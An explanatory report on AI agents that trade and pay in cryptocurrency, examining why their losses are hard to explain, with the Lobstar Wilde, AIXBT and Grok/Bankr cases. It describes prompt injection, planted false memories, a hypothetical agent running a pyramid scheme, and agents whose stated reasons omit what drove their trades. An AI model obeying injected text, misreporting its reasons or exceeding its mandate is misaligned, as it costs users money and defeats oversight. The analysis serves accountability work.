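# AI agents that manage cryptocurrency without explaining their actions: failures, liability and auditable decisions

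## Wallets, agents and what a blockchain records

An AI agent that manages cryptocurrency is a program that uses a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) to choose payments and trades, and carries them out without a person approving each one. In 2026 some of the largest crypto companies opened such agents to ordinary customers. When an agent moves money on a blockchain, anyone can look up the amount, the time and the two addresses, but often nobody can say why the agent made the transfer. The reason may be stored in a company's database, it may have been lost when the program finished its turn, or the model may have recorded a reason that had nothing to do with its choice. A user who has lost money therefore starts with an exact record of the transfer but little evidence of why it happened or who should be held responsible.

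### Wallets, keys and contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, hold in identical copies. The nodes agree on each new batch of entries (a block), and afterwards no single node can alter it. The entries belong to addresses, which are strings of characters rather than names. An ordinary address has a private key, a secret number that lets anyone who knows it produce the digital signature that authorises spending from that address. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, Algithami (2026) calls the key a bearer asset because possession alone gives control, as with cash. The access code that a program uses for an ordinary web service is different because its issuer can limit what it permits or revoke it.

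A wallet is the keys and the software that uses them. It can change entries in the ledger, but it contains no coins.

Ether is the native currency of Ethereum, the blockchain used in most of the examples here. Other assets on Ethereum are tokens. A token is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can hold funds and move them by fixed rules. The token's contract keeps a table of who owns how many units, and sending a token means having the contract update the sender's and recipient's rows. Stablecoins are tokens whose issuers aim to keep their price steady, usually at one dollar. Agents also deal with smart contracts that work as exchanges or lenders, and some operate through a vault, a contract that holds one user's funds and restricts what the agent may do with them.

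### The agent's loop

An agent's model takes in text and produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else by running a loop. It reads the current state, which includes balances, prices, open positions and perhaps news or messages. It builds a prompt from that state and the user's instructions, sends it to the model and receives an answer. It then parses the answer, extracting the part that names an action in a fixed format (such as "buy", the token and the amount), and checks the action against any limits. Finally, it signs a matching transaction with the private key and submits it to the network.

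DX Terminal Pro, a trading event run by the laboratory DX Research Group, followed this pattern with real ether for 21 days in February and March 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that each agent repeated the loop about every five minutes, and that the model had to return exactly one action (buy, sell or observe) and a rationale each time. An earlier study of the same event, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), distinguishes user settings that were added to the prompt as preferences for the model to follow from those, such as the maximum trade amount, that code outside the model enforced as hard limits.

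The harness needs only the action from the model's answer to build a transaction, so any reason the model wrote down is lost at the parsing step unless somebody decided to save it. Running the same prompt again later is a poor substitute for a saved reason. Algithami points out that a language model's output can vary between runs on identical input, because the model samples its words from a range of likely ones.

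### Which programs count as agents

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between agents, give a definition with four parts. An autonomous financial agent is software that runs on one or more large language models and that

1. keeps a lasting state which includes financial assets or the means to pay, such as a wallet, an account or a delegated payment credential;
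2. plans and executes financial transactions independently;
3. operates without human approval of each transaction; and
4. interacts with outside systems such as blockchains, payment networks, exchanges and other agents.

The definition excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules, chatbots that give financial advice but cannot act on it, and "co-pilots" that wait for a person to confirm. Losses involving these systems are easier to explain than losses caused by an autonomous agent. With a fixed-rule bot, a programmer can read the rule and see which condition fired. With a chatbot or co-pilot, a person made the final decision, and others can ask that person about it. An autonomous agent has no readable rule, and no person makes the final decision. Mao and colleagues also grade autonomy from level 0, where the program only advises, to level 3, where people set broad goals and never look at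 single transactions. They focus, as this report does, on level 3 and on level 2, where the agent acts within policy limits and people review its work from time to time.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous as a common misconception. It distinguishes a program that acts on its own perception and learning from one that nobody can tamper with or shut down. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy, but it does provide automation by letting the agent trade without human approval. A program connected to a conventional financial service can do the same without a blockchain.

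The objection is right, but it weakens the four-part definition less than it might seem to, since the third condition requires only the absence of approval, which Allen and colleagues call automation. The objection is useful in practice for assigning blame, because somebody rents the server, pays for the model and could have shut the agent down, although doing so would not recover the lost money.

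AI agents already manage real funds. In June 2026 the American exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from a customer's account. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) describes it as a separate account for which users set spending limits. But Coinbase's own announcement said that the agent could use either an isolated portfolio or the main account, and that exact rules on trade size and spending would come "soon". Binance, a rival exchange, offers an Agentic Wallet with its own balance. MPost's *Binance Wallet Rolls Out Agentic Wallet* reports that an agent can send funds from this wallet only to addresses in the user's address book. Trust Wallet's kit for developers lets agents execute transactions on more than 25 blockchains. *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for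 Autonomous Crypto Transactions*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes that launch as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible but nobody had reported any.

Claims that a product trades autonomously deserve some suspicion. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined investment agents whose associated tokens had reached a combined valuation of more than $3 billion, and found that many of the sampled projects gave no clear evidence of trading autonomously. Interviews with developers suggested that a substantial share were basic connections to another company's service. A person may therefore have caused a loss that a project attributes to "the agent", and the blockchain will not show whether that happened.

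### What a transaction shows and omits

Ethereum's documentation page *Transactions* lists everything that a sender submits. Apart from the fields that set the fee, a transaction contains the following.

| Field | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| From | The address that signs and pays | Who controls the address, and whether a person or a program signed |
| To | The receiving address, or the contract that the transaction calls | Who stands behind that address |
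| Value | The amount of ether | Why this amount |
| Input data (optional) | The contract function and its arguments | Why this function with these arguments |
| Signature | Proof that a holder of the private key authorised the transaction | What led to the signing |
| Nonce | The running number of the account's transactions | Every decision that ended without a transaction |

A transaction's time is the timestamp of the block that includes it. After some minutes the block becomes "finalized", and then only an attack on the whole network, costing many billions of dollars, could change it.

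When the asset is a token, the "to" field holds the address of the token's contract, and the recipient's address is in the input data. In the documentation's example, the first four bytes of that data, a9059cbb, select a function called "transfer". The next 32 bytes hold the recipient's address, and the last 32 hold the amount, 990,206,452 of the token's smallest units. Newer wallets can translate such data into a sentence such as "swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH". The documentation calls that sentence the transaction's "exact intent", meaning only what the transaction will do.

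A transaction has no field for the user's instruction, the prices and messages the model read, the model's name and version, its reason, or the person or company responsible. Developers could put some of this in the input data of a plain transfer, which accepts anything, but nothing requires them to, and the network would not check whether the text was true. Although the page describes the sending account as one "managed by a human", a transaction that an agent signs has the same form as one that a person signs.

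The table's last row is more important than it looks, because in DX Terminal Pro the agents' models ran 7.5 million times and produced about 300,000 actions on the blockchain. Roughly 24 of every 25 runs therefore left no public trace. If an agent loses money because it did nothing while a price collapsed, the ledger doesn't record any of the moments when it could have sold.

Allen and colleagues write that blockchains "make transactions transparent, not reasoning". They add that even a blockchain entry recording a question, the model that received it and the model's answer would not prove that the model produced that answer. Proving this requires special hardware or computationally intensive cryptography.

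### Why errors are hard to stop and reverse

A bank statement does not explain a payment either. The difference lies in what can happen next. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, a position paper, argue that four properties of blockchains make the harm that agents do harder to stop and to undo. (Juels is also an editor of the survey that objects to the word "autonomous".)

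Marino and Juels use "sovereignty" to mean that no one is in charge. Conventional money passes through banks, which can halt a payment or freeze an account, either by choice or because a government requires it. To stop a blockchain transaction, someone would need to control most of the network's nodes. Immutability means that accepted entries are permanent. A bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient, but a blockchain has no equivalent. Smart contracts are permanent too, so a faulty or fraudulent contract that an agent deploys can keep taking people's money after the agent has stopped running. Pseudonymity means that ledger entries carry addresses instead of names, so a victim may fail to find the operator, and an observer may be unable to tell an agent's activity from a person's. Trustless exchange lets strangers deal with each other because a contract pays out automatically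 once its conditions are met. Marino and Juels worry here mostly about agents that hire criminals. Of the four properties, this one matters least for honest mistakes, though automatic payouts do remove the chance for a person to question a payment before it is made.

In their main example, which is invented, an operator tells an agent to grow its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. They also mention real mishaps. For example, they say an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip.

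Marino and Juels accept that the harm is milder because people can sometimes intervene. Exchanges and other places where people swap crypto for ordinary money can identify customers and block them, as can companies that keep keys on their customers' behalf. Stablecoin issuers can freeze or confiscate their tokens. Some smart contracts contain an "escape hatch" that lets somebody intervene, and Ethereum has rolled back its history at least once. But Marino and Juels reply that an agent can learn to avoid such interventions, for instance by using exchanges with lax checks or services that mix funds to hide their origin.

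That reply works for a malicious agent, but much less well for a customer's agent that gets an amount wrong, because such an agent is not hiding from anyone. Trades inside an exchange account, such as those Coinbase's product allows, generally change the exchange's own books and may never reach a blockchain. In that case the public can't see them, but one identifiable company holds the records and can act on them. A mistaken stablecoin payment can in principle be recovered if the issuer agrees to act before the recipient swaps the tokens for something else. The argument is strongest, and seems correct, for ether sent from a self-held wallet to a stranger's address.

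### Four ways an explanation can be missing

"The agent gave no explanation" can describe four different situations, and each calls for a different repair.

The model may never have produced an explanation. If a harness requests only an order, the model returns just a token and an amount. Asking the model to explain afterwards produces a new text about an old decision, not a record from the time it was made. DX Terminal Pro avoided this gap by requiring a rationale with every action.

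The agent may also have generated an explanation that nobody saved. Saving only part of the record is nearly as bad as saving none, because a rationale that mentions strong momentum means little without the prices the model saw and the instructions it was working under. To trace past trades in the live system that followed DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues match each trade to its specific turn and attempt, and to the versions of the prompt template and user settings in force at that turn, never the current ones. This is impossible if the harness overwrites its old templates.

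Sometimes an explanation exists but isn't public. Anyone can query the DX Terminal Pro trades on a public dashboard, but the laboratory keeps the logs of what the models read and wrote in its own database. There are decent reasons to keep such logs private, since others could trade against a published strategy. But outsiders who want to know why a vault sold at a loss, including the person who lost the money, can find out only if the laboratory agrees to share them.

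In the remaining case, the explanation is kept and public but unfaithful, meaning that it does not name the factors that changed the decision. To detect this, researchers have to run experiments, such as altering an input to see whether the action changes. Barton and colleagues found something close to this in the later system, where agents traded with borrowed money, most of it simulated. An exchange liquidates, or forcibly closes, such a position once the price has moved far enough against the trader. The laboratory prompted the models to calculate and state how far away that price was before opening a position, hoping that they would then trade smaller. The models stated it in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but chose the same sizes anyway. Positions opened with the calculation were liquidated more often than the others (5.8% against 1.2%). A complete archive of those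 turns would not have helped, because it would contain both the calculation and the trade without showing that the calculation had no effect on the trade's size.

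## How agents have lost funds, and why the causes are disputed

On 22 February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, the agent whose mistaken tip Marino and Juels mention, sent about 52.4 million tokens to a stranger who had asked it for roughly $320. Headlines put the loss as high as $450,000. The transfer is on a public ledger, the agent posted about it on X, and its creator published a technical account. Even so, people have proposed at least four causes: a misplaced decimal point, the agent's memory loss, bad arithmetic and a publicity stunt.

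### What Lobstar Wilde was supposed to do

Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, built the agent with OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written as pashpashpash, he describes giving the agent an X account, access to trading protocols and a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the native currency of the Solana blockchain.

Accounts of the agent's mandate differ. HodlFM and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* both describe a trading experiment meant to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, and both cite a post in which Pash said he had told the agent to make no mistakes. In his later account, Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun. SolanaFloor adds that he advised other developers to shape an agent's personality and motives instead of telling it what not to do. A $300 gift to a stranger is consistent with the later account but hard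 to reconcile with the goal of making $1 million. Neither Pash nor the two outlets reproduce the agent's prompt, so it is unclear whether the agent should have been tipping anyone.

Soon after the launch, strangers created a token called LOBSTAR and assigned 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet, which also earned fees when people traded the token. LOBSTAR is a memecoin, a token with no business behind it that people trade for amusement or quick profit. According to Pash, the agent read Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, a book about why excess wealth must be squandered, and then made a habit of picking out people begging in its replies, buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending them the tokens and mocking them in public.

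The stranger in the 22 February incident, an X user called treasure David, wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. HodlFM reports that the transfer took place at 4:32 pm UTC. Chloe, writing for the news site ChainCatcher, lists social engineering (using a false story to get one's way) among the weaknesses that the incident exposed. The story may explain why the agent paid him something, but nothing in his request for 4 SOL would explain a thousandfold increase in the amount.

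### What the tokens were worth

The figures for the loss differ by a factor of more than ten, mainly because they measure different things. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* (Oramas, 2026) values the tokens at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and at over $420,000 later. HodlFM gives $441,788 for the time of the transfer. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026) uses a rounder number, as did Pash. The last column below divides each amount by 52.4 million tokens.

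| Amount | Source | What it measures | Implied price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $40,000 | HodlFM, SolanaFloor, Oramas | What the recipient got for selling them | $0.0008 |
| $250,000 | Oramas | Market value at the transfer | $0.0048 |
| $441,788 | HodlFM | Market value at the transfer | $0.0084 |
| $450,000 | Godbole, Pash | Headline value | $0.0086 |
| Almost $550,000 | SolanaFloor | Value when the article appeared | $0.0105 |

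The second and third rows can't both be right for the same minute. Most likely, $250,000 is closer to the value at the time, and some journalists multiplied the tokens by a price that had since risen. The agent's own post and HodlFM's post on X both gave a figure of a quarter of a million dollars, although HodlFM's article used the higher one.

A seller could not have received any of these market values for the tokens. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and received 16% of the lower valuation, or 9% of the higher one. An article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC puts the token's liquidity, the money available to trade against it, at only $300,000, so such a large sale pushed the price down as it went through.

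It is also unclear how much of his own money Pash lost. He had supplied SOL, and strangers had given the agent its LOBSTAR for free. HodlFM writes that the bot lost its "entire holdings", but SolanaFloor specifies its entire holdings of LOBSTAR. Pash says the attention generated enough trading fees to bring the wallet to over $300,000 by the end of the day, six times what he had put in.

The summary by Marino and Juels contains two errors. The request was for 4 SOL, which the various accounts convert to between $300 and $366, not the $100 they give. They also say the mistake raised SOL's price by 32%, but the price that jumped was LOBSTAR's. SOL had a market value of tens of billions of dollars, so one mistaken tip could hardly have moved its price by a third. Accounts also disagree on the launch date. SolanaFloor and ForkLog give 20 February, while HodlFM gives 21 February and then puts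 the loss three days later, which doesn't match its own date for the transfer.

### The decimal theory

An onlooker on X who goes by Branch proposed that the agent had put the decimal point in the wrong place. The theory depends on how blockchains store amounts. A token's ledger entries count only whole numbers of its smallest unit, and a setting called "decimals" tells software where the point belongs. LOBSTAR has six decimals, so one token is 1,000,000 units. In the posts that HodlFM quotes, Branch suggests that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but used the wrong number of decimals:

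- with six decimals, 52,439 × 10⁶ = 52,439,000,000 units, which is 52,439 tokens;
- with nine decimals, 52,439 × 10⁹ = 52,439,000,000,000 units, which the network reads as 52,439,000 tokens.

Branch named the stablecoin USDC as the asset with nine decimals, but on Solana USDC has six and SOL has nine. The calculation still works with SOL, and an agent handling a request for 4 SOL might well apply SOL's nine decimals to another token.

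COIN360 attributes to observers a looser version of the theory, that the agent confused human-readable amounts with raw units. The arithmetic rules this out. With six decimals, that confusion changes an amount by a factor of a million, so the agent would have tried to send either 52 billion tokens, about fifty times the total supply, or about a twentieth of one token.

Branch's own version requires 52,439 tokens to have been worth about as much as 4 SOL, which Branch put at $366 and Pash at $320. The tokens were worth $250 at the lower valuation and $442 at the higher one, so neither matches. This isn't enough to reject the theory, because the price was moving fast. A price between $0.0061 and $0.0070 would produce a match, and HodlFM reports that LOBSTAR later climbed from $0.0038 to about $0.011.

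But even a good match would be weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody saw the agent request 52,439 tokens; the figure is the amount transferred divided by a thousand. If we pick a wallet balance at random (spread evenly on a logarithmic scale) and divide it by whichever power of ten brings it closest to $320, the result will be within a factor of 1.4 of $320 about three times in ten. Branch had a specific reason for choosing a thousand, which makes the near match slightly stronger evidence.

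The bigger problem with the decimal-error explanation is that the agent's full balance went in a single transfer, according to blockchain records cited by COIN360. A decimal error would have multiplied the intended amount by a thousand, and there is no reason the result should equal the wallet's balance. A smaller result would have left some tokens behind, and the network would have rejected a larger one.

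The theory spread anyway, without its original qualifications. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports a coding error as the cause, citing one outlet that was citing another. Gadget Review's *Epic Crypto Fail* places the decimal error in an "older OpenClaw framework". Pash did say that he was running an old version, but he was discussing a different bug. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, says instead that the agent misinterpreted the request. That entry is labelled "AI generated".

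### The forgotten allocation

Pash blames the way OpenClaw stores what an agent has learned. One store is the current conversation, and another is a set of note files on disk. OpenClaw loads these files into the prompt at the start of every session, and the agent can also search them by meaning. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. Just before compaction, it prompts the agent to write down anything important. OpenClaw's documentation also lists this "pre-compaction memory flush".

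In Pash's telling, the loss then happened as follows.

1. A tool name in the agent's conversation exceeded a limit of 200 characters. The company serving the model rejected every further request, so the session was stuck. Compaction needs a working model, so neither the summary nor the memory flush ran.
2. Pash started a new session. The note files loaded as usual, but the agent had never written in them that strangers had given it 5% of the LOBSTAR supply.
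3. He told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up its habit of tipping beggars again, but not the state of its wallet.
4. When treasure David's plea arrived, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. It saw 52 million tokens and took all of them for the new purchase.
5. It sent the whole balance.

This account explains why the transfer matched the balance, whereas under the decimal theory the match would be a coincidence. It also comes from the person best placed to read the agent's files, but it has gaps.

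The crash does not seem to have erased the memory. Pash writes that the knowledge of the allocation existed only in a session the agent could no longer load, but also that the agent read transcripts of its old conversations with a tool for searching them. If the earlier conversation mentioned the allocation, as he says it did, the information was probably still on disk and the agent either didn't find it or didn't use it. A better crash routine might not have prevented this retrieval failure.

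Memory loss alone also does not explain the mistake. At $300 for 52 million tokens, each token would have cost $0.000006, roughly a thousandth of the market price at which the agent had just traded. Even if the agent remembered nothing about the previous week, comparing the number of tokens it had bought with the number it was about to send would have exposed the error. Pash partly concedes this when he says that the agent checked its balance after the purchase instead of before.

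Pash says the agent "assumed" the 52 million tokens were its purchase, but he quotes no reasoning text from the moment of the transfer. He may have read such text, or he may have inferred the assumption from the outcome.

Anyone can check part of his account. If it is right, the ledger should show the agent's wallet buying about $300 worth of LOBSTAR shortly before 4:32 pm. HodlFM and SolanaFloor both cite ledger data for the recipient's sale, but neither reports looking for the agent's purchase. SolanaFloor cites only Pash for the claim that the agent made it.

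The number of tokens bought would be more informative than the fact of a purchase, because the agent usually bought tokens before giving them away, which is also compatible with Branch's decimal theory. Suppose the wallet held *B* tokens and the agent bought *N* more, intending to give away only those *N*. It would have transferred *B* + *N* tokens if Pash's account is right, and 1,000 × *N* if the decimal theory is right. These totals are equal only if *B* was exactly 999 times *N*. A purchase of 60,000 tokens, for example, would rule out the decimal theory, while a purchase of 52,439 would make it plausible again. If the agent bought no tokens, Pash's account fails, because the purchase is its central step.

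Until somebody publishes that check, Pash's explanation is the better of the two, mostly because of the emptied balance, but it is still only his own account of his mistake.

### The agent's own explanation, and the suspicion of a stunt

Lobstar Wilde also offered explanations. In a post quoted by ForkLog, it said that it had tried to send a beggar four dollars. The request was for 4 SOL, worth about eighty times as much. Four dollars would have bought between 475 and 840 tokens at the two valuations, which fits neither Branch's theory nor Pash's $300 purchase. The post may have been a joke, since the agent's whole public manner was comic. According to the MEXC article, the agent also blamed its inability to do real arithmetic without hallucinating (making up) results.

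Neither statement is good evidence about the decision, because the agent's explanations came after a person had told it that something had gone wrong. Pash recalls that people on X contacted him, that he suspected an attack, and that he pointed out the transfer to the agent, which then started to joke about it.

Some users on X suspected that the mistake was deliberate. There was a clear motive, since SolanaFloor reports that within 24 hours LOBSTAR reached a market value of about $13 million on $42 million of trading, and trading paid fees to the agent's wallet. HodlFM notes that no public confirmation supports the suspicion. Staging the transfer would also have been risky, because the recipient's sale briefly cut the token's market value to about $600,000. But a staged transfer would look the same as an accidental one on the ledger. The full session transcript, including Pash's messages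 to the agent, could show whether he had ordered the transfer, but it is stored on equipment he controls, so a sceptic would want proof that he had not edited it.

Marino and Juels divide AI harms into those caused by error, by human misuse and by misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was an error if the agent misread its balance, and misuse if somebody staged it. If the agent's real mandate was to reach $1 million, even its $300 tips were arguably a small case of misalignment, because it had started giving money away after reading a book.

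### AIXBT: a hijacked control panel or a deceived model

Lobstar Wilde's creator says that no attacker was involved in that case, but everyone agrees that there was one in the AIXBT case. In March 2025, AIXBT sent about 55.5 ether to an outsider. HodlFM values the transfer at $106,200, or about $1,900 per ether, and Marino and Juels round it to $100,000. The dispute is over how the attacker got AIXBT to send the ether.

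HodlFM writes that the attacker compromised the dashboard that operators use to manage the agent, then prompted the agent to make the transfer. Marino and Juels call the incident a "command injection attack", which suggests that the agent mistook hostile text for a legitimate instruction.

Language models are open to that kind of deception because the harness puts strangers' text into the same prompt as the user's instructions. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give strangers' text less authority, but the model has only a learned tendency to follow those labels. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this weakness by writing text that the agent will read and treat as an instruction. The attack is more dangerous against an agent that can sign transactions than against a chatbot, because the agent may give away its funds.

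If AIXBT sent the funds in response to a stranger's public message, the model failed to distinguish an outsider from its operator. But the model may have worked as designed if the attacker entered the order through a hijacked dashboard, because its developers had set it up to follow instructions from there. HodlFM's wording also allows a combination, in which the attacker broke into the dashboard and then used it to prompt the agent, which would make the break-in the decisive failure.

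The two versions call for different repairs. One requires training the model to resist persuasion and the other requires a login that is harder to steal, and neither repair would prevent the other kind of loss. A spending cap would have limited the loss in either case. The ledger can't show which version is true, because in both the agent's own key produced a valid signature.

A log of dashboard logins, with times and network addresses, would show whether an intruder got in. The prompt that the model read just before the transfer would show which words led to it. But an order typed into the dashboard by an intruder looks the same in the prompt as one typed by the operator, so the log also has to record the channel and login that each passage of the prompt came from.

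### Planted memories

Many agents keep notes from one conversation and read them in later ones, so an attacker can plant a false note and be gone by the time a suitable request leads the agent to move money. Patlan and colleagues (2025), whom Marino and Juels cite on attacks by outsiders, studied this in agents built with ElizaOS, a framework for creating and running crypto agents. They planted a false memory through Discord, a chat service, and the agent retrieved it while working on X because the two platforms shared the same memory.

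An experiment like this shows that the attack is possible, but not how often thieves use it. After a loss, investigators should look beyond the conversation that led to the payment, because it may contain nothing hostile. An honest user may have asked for an ordinary transfer, and the agent may have relied on notes that were wrong. Even with a complete record of that conversation, an investigator would tend to blame the user or a random model error, when the cause was a message from another person, on another service, perhaps weeks earlier.

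Lobstar Wilde's memory failed without an attacker. One entry was missing, and by Pash's account the agent then acted sensibly given the information it had about its wallet. A false entry can do the same damage. In OpenClaw, text the agent reads can also affect it in later sessions. Pash says the agent kept rewriting the file that defined its identity to include lessons from whatever it had read, and OpenClaw loaded that file into every new session. Nobody attacked the agent through what it read, but if a harness saves only the current version of such a file, there is no way to find out which source changed it, or when.

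### Grok and Bankr: two systems, one transfer

Losses are even harder to explain when one company's system writes the text and another's makes the payment. In May 2026, a transfer of 3 billion DRB tokens involved both Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankr, a service that carries out crypto transactions from written requests. Grok replies publicly to people on X. An otherwise harmless chatbot reply becomes a payment order if a service with access to a wallet accepts it as one.

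In an arrangement like this, an investigator would need both companies' logs and a way to match a particular reply to a particular transaction. Grok's logs could show who had prompted it and what it wrote, but not why Bankr treated the words as authority to pay. Bankr's logs could show which account the order came from and what permissions that account had, but not whether an outsider had steered the chatbot into writing the order.

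At least 14 Bankr wallets were later compromised. The number of wallets is not evidence that thieves exploited the same weakness again. They could have emptied many wallets by stealing keys or login details, without deceiving any model, or by finding one message that worked on many agents. The resulting transactions would look alike, but investigators could distinguish the two causes by comparing records of access to the keys with the messages the service had processed.

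### Which records would have settled each case

| Case | What the ledger showed | What remained unknown | Missing record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | About 52.4 million LOBSTAR going to a stranger in one transfer, and his quick sale | Whether the agent misread its balance, misplaced a decimal point or followed an order to stage the mistake | The unedited session transcript, with the balance it read, the amount it requested and Pash's messages; the public ledger can already test for the purchase |
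| AIXBT, March 2025 | About 55.5 ether going to an attacker's address | Whether the attacker broke into the dashboard, deceived the model or did both | Dashboard login records, and the model's prompt with the origin of each passage |
| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | A transfer of 3 billion DRB | Who prompted the request, and why the paying service accepted it | Matching logs from both services, including the permissions in force |
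| Bankr wallets, later compromise | Transfers out of at least 14 wallets | Whether thieves had the keys or logins, or deceived the agent | Records of key access and of the messages processed before each transfer |
| Planted memory (experiment) | In a real theft, an ordinary payment with a valid signature | Which earlier message had put the false entry into memory | A dated history of every change to the agent's memory, with its source |

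## Whether an agent's stated reasons can be believed

A language model can state a reason that had no effect on its action and omit something that did. Suppose Pash published the full transcript of Lobstar Wilde's session, and it showed the agent writing, just before the transfer, that the 52 million tokens were the ones it had just bought. That sentence would support his account but not prove it, though most readers would consider it proof. The value of a stated reason depends on when the model wrote it and on how reliable such reasons prove when researchers test them.

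### Reasoning text, later accounts and reconstructions

People use the word "explanation" for three things. One is reasoning text, which the model writes before it acts. A model generates its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and on what the model has already written, so the reasoning can change the action. If the model multiplies a price by an amount and copies the result into its order, an error in the multiplication makes the order wrong. But a model may also settle on an order while reading the prompt and then write reasons that don't affect the order.

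DX Terminal Pro's agents wrote reasoning text and then added the short rationale that the harness required with each action. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* prints part of the final prompt, which called for one or two lines naming the user's strategy or setting and the key market signal. A model that follows this instruction will cite a market signal regardless of what led to its decision.

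People also ask agents to explain a trade afterwards. If the new prompt includes the old reasoning text, the model can repeat it. Otherwise it has to infer a likely motive from the record, much as a stranger would, because it keeps no other trace of the computation that produced the trade. Lobstar Wilde's jokes about its mistake are an example of an account given after the event.

An analyst can also reconstruct the cause of a decision without relying on the model's own account, either by rerunning the decision with altered inputs or by examining the model's internals, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing the answer. The DX Research Group paper mentions work by the company Concordance, which gave models prompts in the event's format, found internal representations of the market, and could use some of them to influence the output. Examining internals requires access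 to the model's weights (the stored numbers that define it), which a customer of ChatGPT or Claude does not have.

Developers sometimes call a trading system explainable because it writes out its reasoning. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Memecoin Copy Trading* (2026), for example, proposes an "explainable" system that splits the decision to copy another trader into four subtasks and assigns them to specialised agents. The split should help an investigator find which agent introduced a claim, but the investigator would need a further test to find out whether the claim changed the trade.

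### Changing one input at a time

To test whether an explanation is faithful, that is, whether it names the factors that changed a decision, researchers take the prompt behind that decision, change one factor, hold the rest fixed and run both versions many times. The effect of the factor is the difference in how often the model takes the action:

effect = P(action | original prompt) − P(action | prompt with one factor changed)

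They then count how many explanations from the original runs mention that factor.

The figures in this example are invented. An agent sees a token called PUPPY and buys it in 120 of 200 runs. The researchers change one factor at a time and run each altered prompt 200 times.

| Change to the prompt (invented data) | Purchases after the change | Effect | Original 120 explanations that mention the factor |
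|---|---|---|---|
| Token's name becomes LEDGER | 70 of 200 | 25 points | 6 (5%) |
| Trading volume halved | 60 of 200 | 30 points | 108 (90%) |
| Number of holders halved | 118 of 200 | 1 point | 84 (70%) |

The agent's explanations are roughly accurate about volume, which they usually mention and which strongly affects its decisions. They are wrong about two other factors. They rarely mention the token's name, though it matters nearly as much as volume, and most of them mention the number of holders, though it has almost no effect. The liquidation distances that Barton and colleagues had their agents calculate also seem to have had almost no effect, since the agents stated the figure and then traded the same size anyway.

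The name accounts for at least 50 of the 120 purchases (120 minus the 70 that happened without it). At most 6 of those 50 came with an explanation that mentioned the name, so at least 44 explanations left out a deciding factor. The other 70 purchases may have had nothing to do with the name, and an explanation that cited only volume may have been accurate for them. The test cannot show which purchases belong to which group. A user who lost money on one PUPPY trade could show that the agent has a bias and that the bias may well have caused this trade, but not that it did.

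The number of runs also matters. With 200 runs of each version, the margin of error on the 25-point effect is about 10 points either way. With 20 runs it is about 30 points, so the same observed difference could occur by chance even if there were no effect. Replaying a disputed trade once and getting a different answer therefore proves very little.

The test can also miss real causes. If high volume and a rising price were each enough to make the agent buy, removing either one alone would not change its decision, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. They would have to change both together to see the effect, and a prompt with dozens of figures has far too many combinations to test.

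### Animal names and market data

DX Research Group tested whether token names affect which assets models choose. Its benchmark, MEMEbench, reconstructed live trading situations with their market statistics and rotated 383 ticker names (the short names under which assets trade) through them over 18,560 model calls. Because the same data appeared under different names, differences in the data cannot explain why models chose one group of names more often. According to the summary in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, models selected animal names more often than other names, even when their explanations cited market data. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models had similar biases, so switching to another company's model would probably not remove the problem.

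The summary does not give the size of the difference, which is a serious omission because, with this many calls, even a tiny bias would stand out from chance. If half the calls offered an animal name, models picked a given token about 10% of the time, and the calls were independent, a difference of one percentage point would be more than twice its standard error. A difference that small would hardly matter to anyone's savings, but one of 25 points would be alarming. The summary also leaves out how many explanations mentioned the name. MEMEbench is decent evidence that names influence these models and that a market-based explanation does not rule out that influence, but it does not show how often explanations mislead.

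A preference for animal names may be sensible. People buy memecoins largely because they find them funny or expect others to, and several of the best-known ones feature dogs, so a model could have learned that animal names attract buyers. In that case, the explanation should have included that reason, and a user who had asked for trades based on market data would still have a complaint.

One remedy is to hide the names. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon presents BlindTrade, a system that replaces tickers and company names with anonymous labels and then checks whether useful trading signals persist. Jeon's main worry is that a model trained on years of financial news may recall how a particular company's shares did, which would make it look more skilled than it is when tested on old prices. Anonymous labels also deal with the bias in MEMEbench, since a model cannot favour a name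 it never sees. But the agent also loses any useful knowledge associated with the name, such as a company's line of business or a token's history of fraud.

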